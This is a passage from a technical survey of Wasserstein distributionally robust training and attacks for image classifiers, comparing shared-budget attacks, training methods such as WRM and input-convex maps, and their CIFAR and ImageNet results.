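The duality result of Sinha and colleagues gives the same answer. In the order-1 example, a penalty of γ = 1/6 per unit of distance makes the adversary indifferent about moving the last example, because moving it a distance of 6 adds one error and incurs a penalty of 1. The upper bound is then 2/6 plus the average of 5/6, 4/6, 3/6 and 0, which is 83%.

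The adversary chooses a distribution, so it can split an image by altering it only some of the time. Moving a third of the image's mass means altering it one time in three. Splitting matters very little in a large dataset. Only the last image altered before the budget runs out can be split, so in a test set of 10,000 images the split changes the error rate by less than 0.01 percentage points. Staib and Jegelka give a similar bound for general losses, with an error inversely proportional to the number of examples.

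Per-example accuracy depends only on how many examples lie within the radius, while accuracy under a shared budget also depends on how far away the rest are. If the last two examples were at distance 2.1 instead of 3 and 6, a per-example budget of 2 would still give a 50% error rate. An order-1 shared budget of 2 would give 100%, because the four distances add up to 7.2, an average of 1.8 per example.

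### Small budgets and the gradient norm

For a small budget, a formula shows how an adversary should divide it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If the loss does not change too steeply and the order p is greater than 1, then

worst average loss ≈ ordinary average loss + ε × (average of ‖g‖_*^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Bai and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Daniel Bartl and others. Here ‖g‖_* is the dual norm of the gradient, the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of distance. For l_2 distance, the dual norm is the ordinary length of the gradient. For l_infinity distance, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because every pixel can move by the full amount at once. For a two-pixel image with gradient (3, 4), the dual norm is 5 under l_2 and 7 under l_infinity.

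The extra term comes from how the adversary divides its budget among the images to raise the average loss as much as possible. Moving one image a small distance t in its best direction raises its loss by about t × ‖g‖_*. At infinite order, every image moves by ε, so the average loss rises by ε times the average gradient norm. At order 2, the adversary moves each image in proportion to its gradient norm, so the average loss rises by ε times the root mean square of the norms.

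If two images have gradient norms of 1 and 3 and the budget is 0.1, a per-example adversary moves both by 0.1 and raises the average loss by 0.2. An order-2 Wasserstein adversary moves the first by about 0.045 and the second by about 0.134. This keeps the average squared distance at 0.01 but raises the average loss by about 0.224.

A developer can therefore approximate training against a small Wasserstein adversary by adding a gradient penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty favours a model whose loss is flat around each image, and Sinha and colleagues explained WRM's results by the same flatness. A shared budget puts extra weight on the images with the steepest losses. Bai and colleagues sketch but do not test two training methods based on the formula, and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) also addresses training.

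In this approximation, the order p affects only how far each image moves, while the direction depends on the norm. Under l_infinity, the small move that raises the loss most changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under l_2, it changes pixels in proportion to their gradients. Both rules hold whether the images share one budget or each has its own.

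A shared budget thus changes which images the adversary attacks and how hard, but the transport cost of each kind of change still depends on the norm. In the six-pixel row from the introduction, the one-pixel shift still has a higher transport cost than the greying at every order. An adversary with a shared budget can make high-cost changes to a few images, but ordinary camera movements still have a high transport cost.

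The approximation also gives a quick estimate of adversarial accuracy. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 on the whole test set and 2.5 on the images the model misclassifies. If the formula predicts that an attack raises the average loss by 0.4, the model should keep at least 1 − 0.4/(2.5 − 0.5) = 80% of its correct answers. For a batch of 100 images and one common type of network, Bai and colleagues computed their estimates in 0.55 seconds, while AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, took 401 seconds.

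Bai and colleagues call these estimates certified bounds, but the proof holds only up to an error that vanishes as the budget shrinks. Nobody knows the size of that error at a given budget, so the estimates are not proved bounds. At 8/255 in l_infinity, the field's standard radius, the supposed lower bound on accuracy was higher for some networks than their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues explain that the loss of most networks no longer rises linearly at this radius.

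### Attacks that spend a shared budget

Bai and colleagues point out that models trained against a shared budget had usually been tested with per-example attacks, so they built an attack for the shared budget, Wasserstein PGD. At each step, it moves every image in the direction that increases the loss fastest, by a distance that depends on the gradient norm as in the formula above. If the total change exceeds the budget, a projection scales all the changes down by the same factor. When the Wasserstein order is infinite and the norm is l_infinity, the method reduces to ordinary PGD.

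The choice of loss mattered a great deal. Cross-entropy keeps rising as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an attack that maximizes it keeps using budget on images that the model already misclassifies. This does no harm under a per-example budget, because one image's budget cannot be used on another. Under a shared budget, it leaves less for images that the adversary could still turn into errors. Bai and colleagues therefore used a loss that is negative for a correct answer and depends on how far the correct class leads the runner-up. The loss rises to zero at the decision boundary and stays there once the answer is wrong.

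They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks. Each attack ran for 50 steps. The table shows the average accuracy under attack.

| Norm and budget | Per-example, AutoAttack | Order 2, cross-entropy | Order 2, logit ratio | Order 2, logit ratio set to zero after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
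| l_2, 0.5 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

The logit ratio in the table measures the correct class's lead in the same way, but without the cut-off. The 79% accuracy it gives under l_infinity must reflect a weak attack, because the adversary with a shared budget could have copied AutoAttack and reduced accuracy to 57.66%. With the cut-off, the shared budget lowered accuracy by a further 12 to 14 points.

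The networks lost different amounts of accuracy. Two from 2020 had almost equal accuracy under the per-example l_infinity attack, 51.6% and 51.1%, but fell to 29.7% and 39.3% under the order-2 attack. The first probably fell further because, as in the example with distances of 2.1, it had more images just outside the per-example radius.

Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, addressed the same waste differently. They gave the adversary an order-1 budget and added an entropy term that discourages extreme changes. They illustrated the effect on a linear classifier with 1,000 points in a plane. Without the term, the attack pushed misclassified points further and further into the wrong region, whereas with it, points near the boundary moved just far enough to cross.

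Their algorithm, Partial Sinkhorn, represents each altered image as the result of moving brightness between pixels, and part of its procedure comes from Wong and colleagues. This does not make it an attack with shifts or rotations. In the version for which Bertolace and colleagues prove that the reformulation is exact, the cost of moving brightness does not depend on how far it moves. The transport cost therefore equals the l_1 distance between the two images, and the positions of the pixels do not affect it.

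Bertolace and colleagues then attacked linear classifiers that separated the MNIST digits 0 from 1 and 3 from 8. They compared Partial Sinkhorn with the single-step fast gradient sign method, measuring the size of each attack by the average total change per image. Partial Sinkhorn reduced accuracy more for the same amount of change, most clearly when the changes were small. This is fairly weak evidence for the method, because a single-step attack is easy to beat and this one divides its budget evenly among all images. The theory also requires a loss that is convex in the image, which rules out deep networks.

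Le and colleagues provide much stronger tests. Their Wasserstein distributional attack addresses the knapsack directly, in two stages. The first stage looks for the nearest error to each image. From a correctly classified image, it moves towards each of the most likely wrong labels in at most 16 steps of ε/4. When the model's answer becomes wrong, the algorithm halves the last step eight times to locate the boundary more exactly, and it keeps the closest error found. The second stage divides the budget among these errors by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and limits are all linear.

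The experiments covered ten networks on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and four on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. All used the l_infinity norm, with a budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR images and 4/255 for ImageNet. For one network of a common small type on each dataset, the lowest accuracies that any of the tested attacks achieved were:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Per-example budget | Order-2 shared budget | Order-1 shared budget |
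|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

Larger networks kept more of their accuracy but showed the same pattern. The strongest CIFAR-10 network in the comparison scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.82% under a per-example attack. With shared budgets of the same size, its accuracy dropped to 42.57% at order 2 and 28.53% at order 1.

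At order 2, the new search gave the lowest average accuracy on all three datasets, 4 to 7 percentage points below the best rival search. Earlier attacks also became stronger when Le and colleagues used them as the first stage of their procedure. On the small CIFAR-10 network, Wasserstein PGD left 46.71% accuracy when used directly. Accuracy fell to 31.42% when they added candidates from a run with four times the budget, moved the candidates back towards the boundary and optimised how the budget was divided among the images. This comparison does not separate the effects of the three changes. In another test, moving the candidates back towards the boundary alone lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points, depending on the attack and the dataset, because an image that stops just past the boundary leaves more of the budget for the others. Under a per-example budget, which cannot be reallocated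 between images, the full procedure and the direct attacks differed by at most 0.06 points.

All these figures are upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy, since a better search could find misclassified inputs closer to the originals. Le and colleagues' gains over Wasserstein PGD show how far the earlier figures were above the worst case. A model may look robust to a shared budget only because the attack divided that budget poorly among the examples.

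### Ranking models by cross-entropy

Attacks can switch to a loss that stops at the first error, but WRM and most adversarial training still minimise worst-case cross-entropy. Le and colleagues prove two theorems about using worst-case cross-entropy to choose between models. Both hold for every Wasserstein order, including infinity, so they also apply to per-example budgets.

The first theorem gives a condition that a loss must meet to rank models in the same order as robust accuracy (accuracy under the worst distribution the budget allows) for every dataset, radius and pair of models. For each label, the loss must take one value for all correct answers and a higher value for all wrong ones. The lower value may differ between labels, but the gap must be the same. Cross-entropy fails this condition because it gives a barely correct answer a higher loss than a confident correct one.

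The second theorem applies to cross-entropy and several other common losses. For each of these losses and any radius above zero, there are a dataset and two models such that, under attack, one model never errs and the other almost always does, yet the model that almost always errs has the lower worst-case loss.

For example, in a task with two labels, model A always gives the correct label a probability of 51%, so it is never wrong and its cross-entropy is 0.673 everywhere. Model B gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%, except at one distant point where it gives 49%, so its answer there is wrong and its loss is 0.713. Suppose the shared budget lets the adversary send 90% of the mass to that point. Model B then errs 90% of the time, but its average loss is 0.9 × 0.713 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.642, which is lower than A's, so a developer who compares worst-case cross-entropy would choose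 B.

The theorem allows any model, including artificial ones that change their answer at a single point, so it does not show how often real networks behave this way. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the ordinary test set. One of the eight had both higher adversarial accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the first network at every order they tried. They also produced complete reversals with trained networks, but for these they used a dataset of one selected image. Such reversals are possible in practice, but we cannot determine how common they are from a single set of nine networks.

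The certificate of Sinha and colleagues remains valid despite the theorems, so a low certified loss still limits the error rate. However, a model with a higher certified loss may be more accurate under attack.

### Does a real attacker have an average to spend?

The shared budget makes most sense for an attacker who handles many inputs and cares how many succeed in total. Someone uploading thousands of banned images wants as many as possible to pass the filter and has no reason to change them all by the same amount. Images near the decision boundary need only a slight change, so the attacker may accept heavier changes to others. Bai and colleagues motivate their threat model with this flexibility. A per-example attack applies the same limit to every image, regardless of how much change each one needs.

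But the uploader can treat images differently under a per-example budget too, as long as each change stays within the limit. What a shared budget adds is that a smaller change to one image allows a larger change to another. This describes an attacker only if the attacker faces a limit on the total across images. Money, working time and the number of queries to the model can be limited in this way, but none of them is a pixel distance. Once an attack program is running, changing a pixel by 20 brightness steps takes no more money, time or queries than changing it by two.

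A defender's monitoring could impose a total limit on pixel changes. If a company compared the overall statistics of incoming images with those of past images, an attacker would have to keep the whole collection close to normal to stay unnoticed. A few large changes might not shift the average enough to be detected. But none of the attack papers above tests such a monitor, and a monitor might measure features that pixel distances describe badly.

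Most of the limits discussed in the introduction apply to single images. Viewers of an illegal boxing stream have to recognise the fight in that stream, even if other streams are untouched. The same holds for a person inspecting one suspicious photograph. An attacker with only one image, such as a forged passport photo, has no other images to average the perturbation over.

The average also includes inputs that the attacker does not control. If the attacker supplies 1% of the images and the rest stay unchanged, a budget of ε lets each of the attacker's images move by 100ε at order 1, or 10ε at order 2. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no change can exceed an l_infinity distance of 1, so a budget of 8/255 is enough to replace about 3% of a dataset with any images at order 1, or about 0.1% at order 2. The replacements keep their old labels, so if a picture of a cat is replaced with one of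 a truck, the model is marked wrong for classifying it as a truck.

This objection is weaker against the measured results than against the definition. The search by Le and colleagues takes at most 16 steps of ε/4, so it never moves an image further than 4ε. On CIFAR-10 that is 32/255 of the brightness range, a change that people can see but that usually leaves the object recognisable. The low accuracies they report therefore do not depend on replacing whole images. A developer could include such a limit in the threat model by making the transport cost infinite beyond a chosen distance. The adversary would then have both a shared budget and a per-example limit, which seems closer to the uploader's situation than either alone.

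Bai and colleagues treat the shared budget as a measure of how far a dataset may differ from the population it came from, with no attacker involved. An average is natural here because each training image need not have a close counterpart in the population. Staib and Jegelka show that if the population lies within ε₁ of the training data, then guarding against a shared budget of ε₁ + ε₂ on the training data also guards against per-example changes of ε₂ in the population.

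However, ε₁ may be enormous for images. Bai and colleagues cite a bound on the expected distance between a sample of N examples and its population. The bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where n is the number of values in each example. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, so halving the bound would take 2^3072 times as many images. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the true distance may shrink faster than the bound. Bai and colleagues also cite results that avoid the dependence on n under further assumptions about the loss and the data.

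## Later training methods for stronger adversaries

WRM's convergence proof needs a γ above a threshold set by the smoothness constant L. For deep networks, that threshold is so high that the adversary can barely move an image. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, by Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, starts from this problem. With the squared l_2 cost, the gradients of the loss and the penalty balance at the adversary's best altered image, so the image has moved by the length of the loss gradient divided by 2γ. Loose upper bounds on the network's steepest slope, a simpler quantity than L, already reach about a million for AlexNet, an older image classifier. With γ at a million and a gradient of length 10, an image would move by 0.000005. Training on images altered so little would be practically the same as ordinary training.

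Later methods use a lower γ, or replace it with a budget, and lose the guarantee that gradient ascent finds the worst altered image. They differ in how they try to make the adversary strong without that guarantee.

### How separate searches waste transport

Suppose an adversary moves the number 0 to 3 and the number 1 to 2. The squared distances add up to 9 + 1 = 10. Moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 produces the same two altered points, but the total is only 4 + 4 = 8. If both examples have the same label, the average loss is the same, so the first plan adds 2 to the total squared distance without increasing the loss. A map from original to altered points is cyclically monotone if reshuffling the destinations of any number of points never lowers the total squared distance.

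Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the best adversarial map always has this property, regardless of how many peaks the loss has. They measure violations with the Monge gap, which is the average transport cost of a map minus the lowest average cost of reaching the same altered points. An adversary with a positive gap falls short of the worst case by at least γ times the gap.

WRM runs a separate gradient ascent from each example. Two such searches can cross in a plane, but not on a line if their steps are small enough. The paper gives an example with γ = 3 and a loss with two peaks, one of height 200 at (6, 2) and one of height 500 at (−6, −2). The searches start from (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and each climbs the ridge nearest its starting point. The table compares the result with two other uses of the same altered points.

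| Plan | Destination of (−1, 1) | Destination of (1, −1) | Average transport cost | Average loss minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ascent | (2.17, 1.98) | (−3.96, −2.00) | 18.3 | 259 |
| Swapped destinations | (−3.96, −2.00) | (2.17, 1.98) | 14.0 | 272 |
| Same destination for both | (−3.96, −2.00) | (−3.96, −2.00) | 21.7 | 403 |

Swapping removes the wasted transport and gains 13 units. Sending both points towards the higher peak requires more transport but gains far more, because the first search had stopped at the lower peak.

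### Sharing altered points, or learning one map

Multi-start particle ascent builds this exchange into training. It keeps a pool of the current altered versions of all examples in a batch. In each round, every example moves to the point in the pool with the highest loss minus penalty for that example, then climbs from there by gradient ascent. One more exchange follows the final round. If each climb reaches a stationary point, the altered versions stop changing after finitely many rounds. If the data distribution has positive density everywhere, the probability that the result is close to the true worst case approaches 1 as the batch grows. This holds for every positive γ, including values below WRM's threshold.

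The second remedy replaces the separate searches with one learned map. Rockafellar proved that a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it follows the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, the slope of a convex curve never falls as the input rises, so the map keeps points in order. An input-convex neural network represents the convex function. It outputs a single number and is convex in its input because the weights between its layers are positive and its activation functions are convex and never decrease. The gradient of that number with respect to the image is the altered image. Training alternates between several steps that strengthen the map and one step that improves the classifier.

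Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. They first trained it normally for 200 epochs (passes through the data), then for 50 more with each method, using γ = 30 for any method that used a penalty. The attacks stayed within an l_2 distance of 0.5.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
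|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% |
| PGD training | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% |
| Separate ascent, as in WRM | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% |
| Sampling with an entropy term (SDRO) | 90.00% | 53.12% | 49.61% |
| Sampling with interacting particles (WFR) | 91.03% | 53.28% | 50.37% |
| Learned map without the convexity constraint | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% |
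| Input-convex map | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% |

The input-convex map beat PGD training by more than 7 points under AutoAttack and had higher clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points between PGD and AutoAttack, which includes a search that does not use gradients, so hidden gradients probably do not explain the result. Training took about six times as long as PGD training. Accuracy under attack was still low compared with the 75.78% average for the RobustBench networks that Bai and colleagues attacked with the same norm and budget. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not aim for a state-of-the-art training recipe, so the experiment only compares the methods under a weak recipe.

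Wasted transport is also unlikely to explain the gains on CIFAR-10. At γ = 30, moving an image by a distance of 1 is worthwhile only if it raises the loss by more than 30, so altered images should stay well within that distance of their originals. Two photographs that differ by 0.1 in each of their 3,072 values are 5.5 apart. Every altered image is then closer to its own original than to any other photograph, and matching a photograph to another's altered version would incur a penalty of at least 600. Reassigning altered images to different originals therefore cannot lower the total transport cost.

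*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* reports small positive Monge gaps, including 0.0008 for separate ascent, but its estimator gives only upper bounds. Even a true gap of that size would reduce the adversary's gain by only 0.0008 × 30 = 0.024 units of loss. Other differences may matter more, since multi-start ascent took 30 steps per image, compared with 20 for separate ascent, and used different step sizes. The experiments do not run the same steps without the exchange, so they do not isolate its effect. In problems with only a few dimensions, examples lie close together and the exchange can help more, as in the paper's control task with two uncertain physical parameters.

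The strength of the learned map affects accuracy under attack. Its last layer contains a matrix whose rank limits how many directions the map can easily use. Raising that rank from 32 to 512 increased accuracy under PGD from 52.42% to 58.11%, while widening or deepening the rest of the network helped less. Lowering γ in stages from 60 to 30 during training, without resetting the map, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by another 1.2 points.

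### A soft ball with a learned penalty

In WRM, the developer fixes γ and the budget follows from it. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) instead fixes the budget and lets γ adjust during training. It also extends the Wasserstein formulation to TRADES and MART, two popular variants of PGD training.

TRADES adds two terms. One is the ordinary loss on the original image, and the other measures how much the model's answer changes when the adversary alters that image. MART uses a similar second term but gives it more weight when the model assigns the correct label a low probability. Both losses therefore need the original and the altered image at once, whereas the loss in WRM depends only on the altered one. Bui and colleagues solve this by representing each example as a triple (x, x, y), which contains the image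 twice. For a distance d between images, the cost of moving it to (x′, x″, y′) is

c = d(x, x′) if x″ = x and y′ = y, and infinity otherwise

The adversary can alter the first copy, but the infinite cost prevents it from changing the second copy or the label. To recover the standard methods, Bui and colleagues also make the cost infinite whenever d(x, x′) exceeds ε, and give the adversary an average budget of ε. Every permitted move then costs at most ε, so the average cannot exceed the budget. The adversary can therefore move each image anywhere within its own ball of radius ε, regardless of how it moves the others. This is the per-example problem in PGD training, TRADES or MART, depending on the loss.

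The paper's own training method replaces the hard limit at ε with a steeper transport cost. Within the ball of radius ε, the cost equals the distance. Beyond it, the cost rises 1/τ times as fast, where τ is a small number that the developer chooses. On CIFAR-10, τ is 4/255, so the cost rises about 64 times as fast outside the ball as inside. Each attack step moves the image to raise the loss and then pulls it back in proportion to γ, with no projection. After each batch, the algorithm lowers γ if the average transport cost is below ε and raises it if the average is above. The images in a batch therefore influence each other through γ, which does not happen in WRM.

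By the end of training on CIFAR-10, about 78% of the pixels in the altered images had changed by slightly more than ε, but none by more than 1.1ε. To check whether the extra distance explained the gains, Bui and colleagues ran ordinary PGD training with a radius of 0.034, the average their own method had reached, instead of 0.031. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.75 points across six attack strengths, compared with 3.08 points for the soft ball, so the larger radius explains only a small part of the improvement.

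For the main comparison, ResNet-18 networks were trained and then attacked with AutoAttack in the l_infinity norm, with a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, soft ball | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, soft ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 42.5% | 44.8% | 39.3% | 41.9% |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 49.9% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| MART | 48.2% | 49.1% | 44.8% | 48.5% |

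All six changes are positive, but Bui and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of each figure is about 1.6 points, so the smaller gains could be noise. On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, they used all 10,000 test images and found gains of 0.5 to 0.9 points. Under Carlini and Wagner's l_2 attack, the gains on that network were 1.5 to 6.5 points.

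Bui and colleagues found the largest differences on MNIST, where they trained with a radius of 0.3 and attacked with larger ones. Under PGD at 0.4, the TRADES model had 0.6% accuracy and its soft-ball version had 94.5%. The soft-ball model may have seen changes beyond 0.3 during training, and the larger radii were tested only with PGD. WRM itself did not perform reasonably well in their experiments.

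### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

The soft ball lets images influence each other's limits, but Bui and colleagues tested it only with per-example attacks. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) trains directly against a shared budget of order 2. It keeps the TRADES loss but replaces the per-example attack with Wasserstein PGD, which the same team developed.

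That attack is awkward to use in training because the distance it moves each image depends on the root mean square of the gradient norms over the whole dataset, which changes with every weight update. Before each batch, the method estimates this value from a random tenth of the training images. It then runs the attack within the batch, using a budget scaled by the ratio of the batch's root mean square to the dataset's. With an overall budget of 8/255, a batch whose root mean square is 1.5 times the dataset's receives 12/255.

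The attack keeps the loss that stops rising once an answer is wrong. The training step uses cross-entropy instead, because the attack's loss has no gradient for correcting a wrong answer.

The team used the method to fine-tune five RobustBench networks that already resisted per-example attacks. They added small noise to all the weights or reset the last layer, and trained for at most 20 epochs on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracies before and after fine-tuning for the best of the eight settings they tried on each network.

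| Starting network | Clean | Per-example budget | Order-2 shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES network, no extra data | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| 2024 network, no extra data | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| 2020 network, extra photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 2023 network A, 20 million synthetic images | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
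| 2023 network B, 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

All five networks gained 1 to 10 points under the shared budget, but their clean accuracy fell. Only the two networks trained without extra data maintained their per-example robustness, although the abstract says that the method maintains it. The other three lost 1.4 to 3.1 points, probably because fine-tuning on the small original dataset undid some of what they had learned from the extra images.

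Both adversarial columns use 20-step attacks, and the shared-budget attack is essentially the one used in training. Stronger attacks would lower the figures. AutoAttack reduces the original TRADES network's accuracy to 53.08%, about four points below the 57.05% in the table. The drop may be much larger for shared budgets, since the searches by Le and colleagues left another CIFAR-10 network with far lower accuracy than Wasserstein PGD did. The fine-tuned networks resist Wasserstein PGD better than they did before fine-tuning, but some of that improvement may disappear under a search that finds errors closer to the original images.

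### Reweighting examples as well as moving them

A Wasserstein adversary moves examples, while an adversary limited by a divergence only reweights them. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, combine the two. Their measure of how far a distribution Q lies from the data P is

D^c(Q, P) = the least value, over all intermediate distributions R, of [ D(R, P) + W_c(R, Q) ]

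The adversary first reweights the data to obtain R, with a penalty given by the divergence D, and then transports R to Q. Multiplying the transport cost by a very large constant makes the adversary mostly reweight, while a constant that makes this cost small relative to the reweighting penalty makes it mostly move examples.

When D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and γ is fixed, each example first moves to the point that gives its robust surrogate loss φ_γ, as in WRM. Its best weight is then proportional to e^(φ_γ/γ). If two examples have surrogate losses of 1 and 2, the second receives 73% of the weight when γ = 1 and 55% when γ = 5. Some other divergences give no weight to examples whose surrogate loss is below a threshold. The threshold moves during training, so an example with zero weight can regain weight if its loss rises. The calculation adds at most two variables to the millions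 that training already optimises.

Reweighting also lets an adversary that cannot change labels make one label more common, which WRM does not allow. For example, the adversary can represent a hospital where tumours are more common by giving more weight to all the tumour examples. However, Birrell and Ebrahimi measure only resistance to attacks on individual images.

The ARMOR methods build on TRADES, MART and the soft-ball version of PGD training, and their experiments follow the settings of Bui and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, reweighting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 51.8% for TRADES and from 48.2% to 50.6% for MART, but only from 48.4% to 48.6% for soft-ball PGD training. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 3.2 points for TRADES, 5.4 for MART and 1.9 for soft-ball PGD training.

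These comparisons mix results from different runs. Birrell and Ebrahimi copied most of the baseline figures from Bui and colleagues but reran soft-ball PGD training with the published code. On CIFAR-10, their run reached 48.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 81.7% clean accuracy, whereas Bui and colleagues had reported 44.8% and 86.4%. The 3.6-point difference in AutoAttack accuracy between the two runs is larger than any gain from reweighting on that dataset.

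Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, ask how well such training on a finite dataset reflects the population behind it. They compare the lowest worst-case loss that any model in a class can reach on n training examples with the lowest it can reach on the population. For transport alone, the probability that one exceeds the other by more than 2D_n + s is at most

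e^(−2s²n/β²)

Here β is an upper limit on the loss, and D_n measures how flexible the class of models is. With 50,000 examples and s equal to 1% of β, the probability is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. This result extends earlier ones, which covered ordinary Wasserstein costs, to costs that rise gradually outside a ball. A second theorem covers reweighting, but only for classification. Its bound has extra terms for the risk that the training set contains too few examples of some class.

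Under suitable assumptions, D_n shrinks as the dataset grows, but for a flexible network it may dominate the bound, as the error term may in the certificate of Sinha and colleagues. The theorems also concern exact worst cases, which the training methods only approximate. The theorems support the claim that the training problem is sensible, but they don't certify any particular network.

### Results outside the l_p ball

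The table lists one representative CIFAR-10 result for each method. Accuracies can be compared within a row, but not between rows that use different attacks.

| Method | Cost of moving an image | Constraint or penalty | Network | Test attack | Baseline → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-start ascent, *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* | Squared l_2 | Fixed penalty, γ = 30 | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, l_2, 0.5 | PGD training 50.26% → 54.47% |
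| Input-convex map, same paper | Squared l_2 | Fixed penalty, γ = 30 | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, l_2, 0.5 | PGD training 50.26% → 57.71% |
| Soft ball, Bui and colleagues | Distance, rising faster beyond ε | Budget with learned γ | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, l_infinity, 8/255 | TRADES 49.1% → 49.9% |
| Shared-budget fine-tuning, *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* | Squared l_infinity | Order-2 shared budget, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | Wasserstein PGD, l_infinity, 8/255 | TRADES 42.99% → 50.53% |
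| Reweighting, Birrell and Ebrahimi | Zero within ε, infinite beyond | Budget for reweighting and transport | As in Bui and colleagues | AutoAttack, l_infinity, 8/255 | TRADES 49.1% → 51.8% |

The evidence for gains from the soft ball and from reweighting comes only from per-example l_p attacks. Fine-tuning adds a shared budget, but the l_infinity norm still measures how far each image moves. None of these results shows whether a model tolerates a shifted or rotated image.

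Only Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested on independently collected photographs and on images with added noise or blur. The photographs came from CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, newer sets with the same ten categories as CIFAR-10. Ordinary training did better on these two sets (87.12% and 83.14%) than the input-convex map (82.56% and 80.12%) or PGD training (80.28% and 76.81%). The input-convex model also lost more accuracy between the original test set and CIFAR-10.1, 8.9 points against 6.0 for ordinary training.

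On images with artificial noise, blur and weather effects, the ranking of the training methods depended on severity. At the mildest of five levels, ordinary training scored 91.50% and multi-start ascent scored 89.34%. At the most severe, ordinary training fell to 68.41%, while multi-start ascent scored 74.51%.

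## Moving pixel intensity within an image: the attack of Wong and colleagues

The training methods described so far use an l_p norm to measure how much an attack changes an image. Wong and colleagues instead use a transport cost between pixels, and run PGD inside a Wasserstein ball around each image. The gradient step stays much the same, but the projection requires solving an optimisation problem with about a million unknowns for each colour channel of a small photograph.

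### The pixel-level threat model

Let x be the image with every pixel value divided by the total brightness, so that x_i is the share of the brightness at pixel i. A cost matrix C gives the transport cost C_ij between each pair of pixels i and j. Wong and colleagues use the straight-line distance, so C_ij is about 1.41 for diagonal neighbours. An image z lies in the ball of radius ε around x if some transport plan turns x into z at a total cost of at most ε.

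Because the shares add up to 1, the radius limits the average distance brightness travels, counting brightness that doesn't move. A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, base this limit on the intuition that people notice a short shift of brightness less than a long one.

The budget depends on how bright the image is, so equal radii on two datasets do not mean equally strong attacks. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) write the budget explicitly as ε times the total brightness in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*. The pixel values of an average MNIST digit add up to about 100, and those of an average CIFAR-10 photograph to about 1,450. At a radius of 0.1, the adversary can therefore move about 10 units of brightness by one pixel in the digit and about 145 in the photograph.

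The changes in this ball differ greatly from those in an l_infinity ball. In a uniform mid-grey image, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary empty one pixel in ten into a neighbour, which leaves some pixels black and others white. Each of those values changes by 0.5, about 16 times the usual l_infinity limit of 8/255. But the attack cannot lighten the whole image even slightly, because brightness that arrives at one pixel has to leave another. In colour images, brightness also has to stay in its own channel, so red can move only to another position in the red channel. (The definition compares rescaled images and so does not itself rule out dimming, a gap that Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, later closed.)

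### A gradient step and a projection

Each round of the attack starts by raising or lowering each pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. The result, w, is on the same scale as x, but it usually lies outside the ball, and its values may no longer add up to 1.

The projection then looks for the image z in the ball that is closest to w in l_2 distance. It has to find a transport plan Π at the same time, where Π_ij is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j:

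minimise over z and Π: ½‖w − z‖²

subject to:

- row i of Π adds up to x_i, for every pixel i
- column j of Π adds up to z_j, for every pixel j
- the sum of Π_ij × C_ij over all pairs is at most ε

The first two conditions make Π a coupling of x and z, and the last limits its transport cost.

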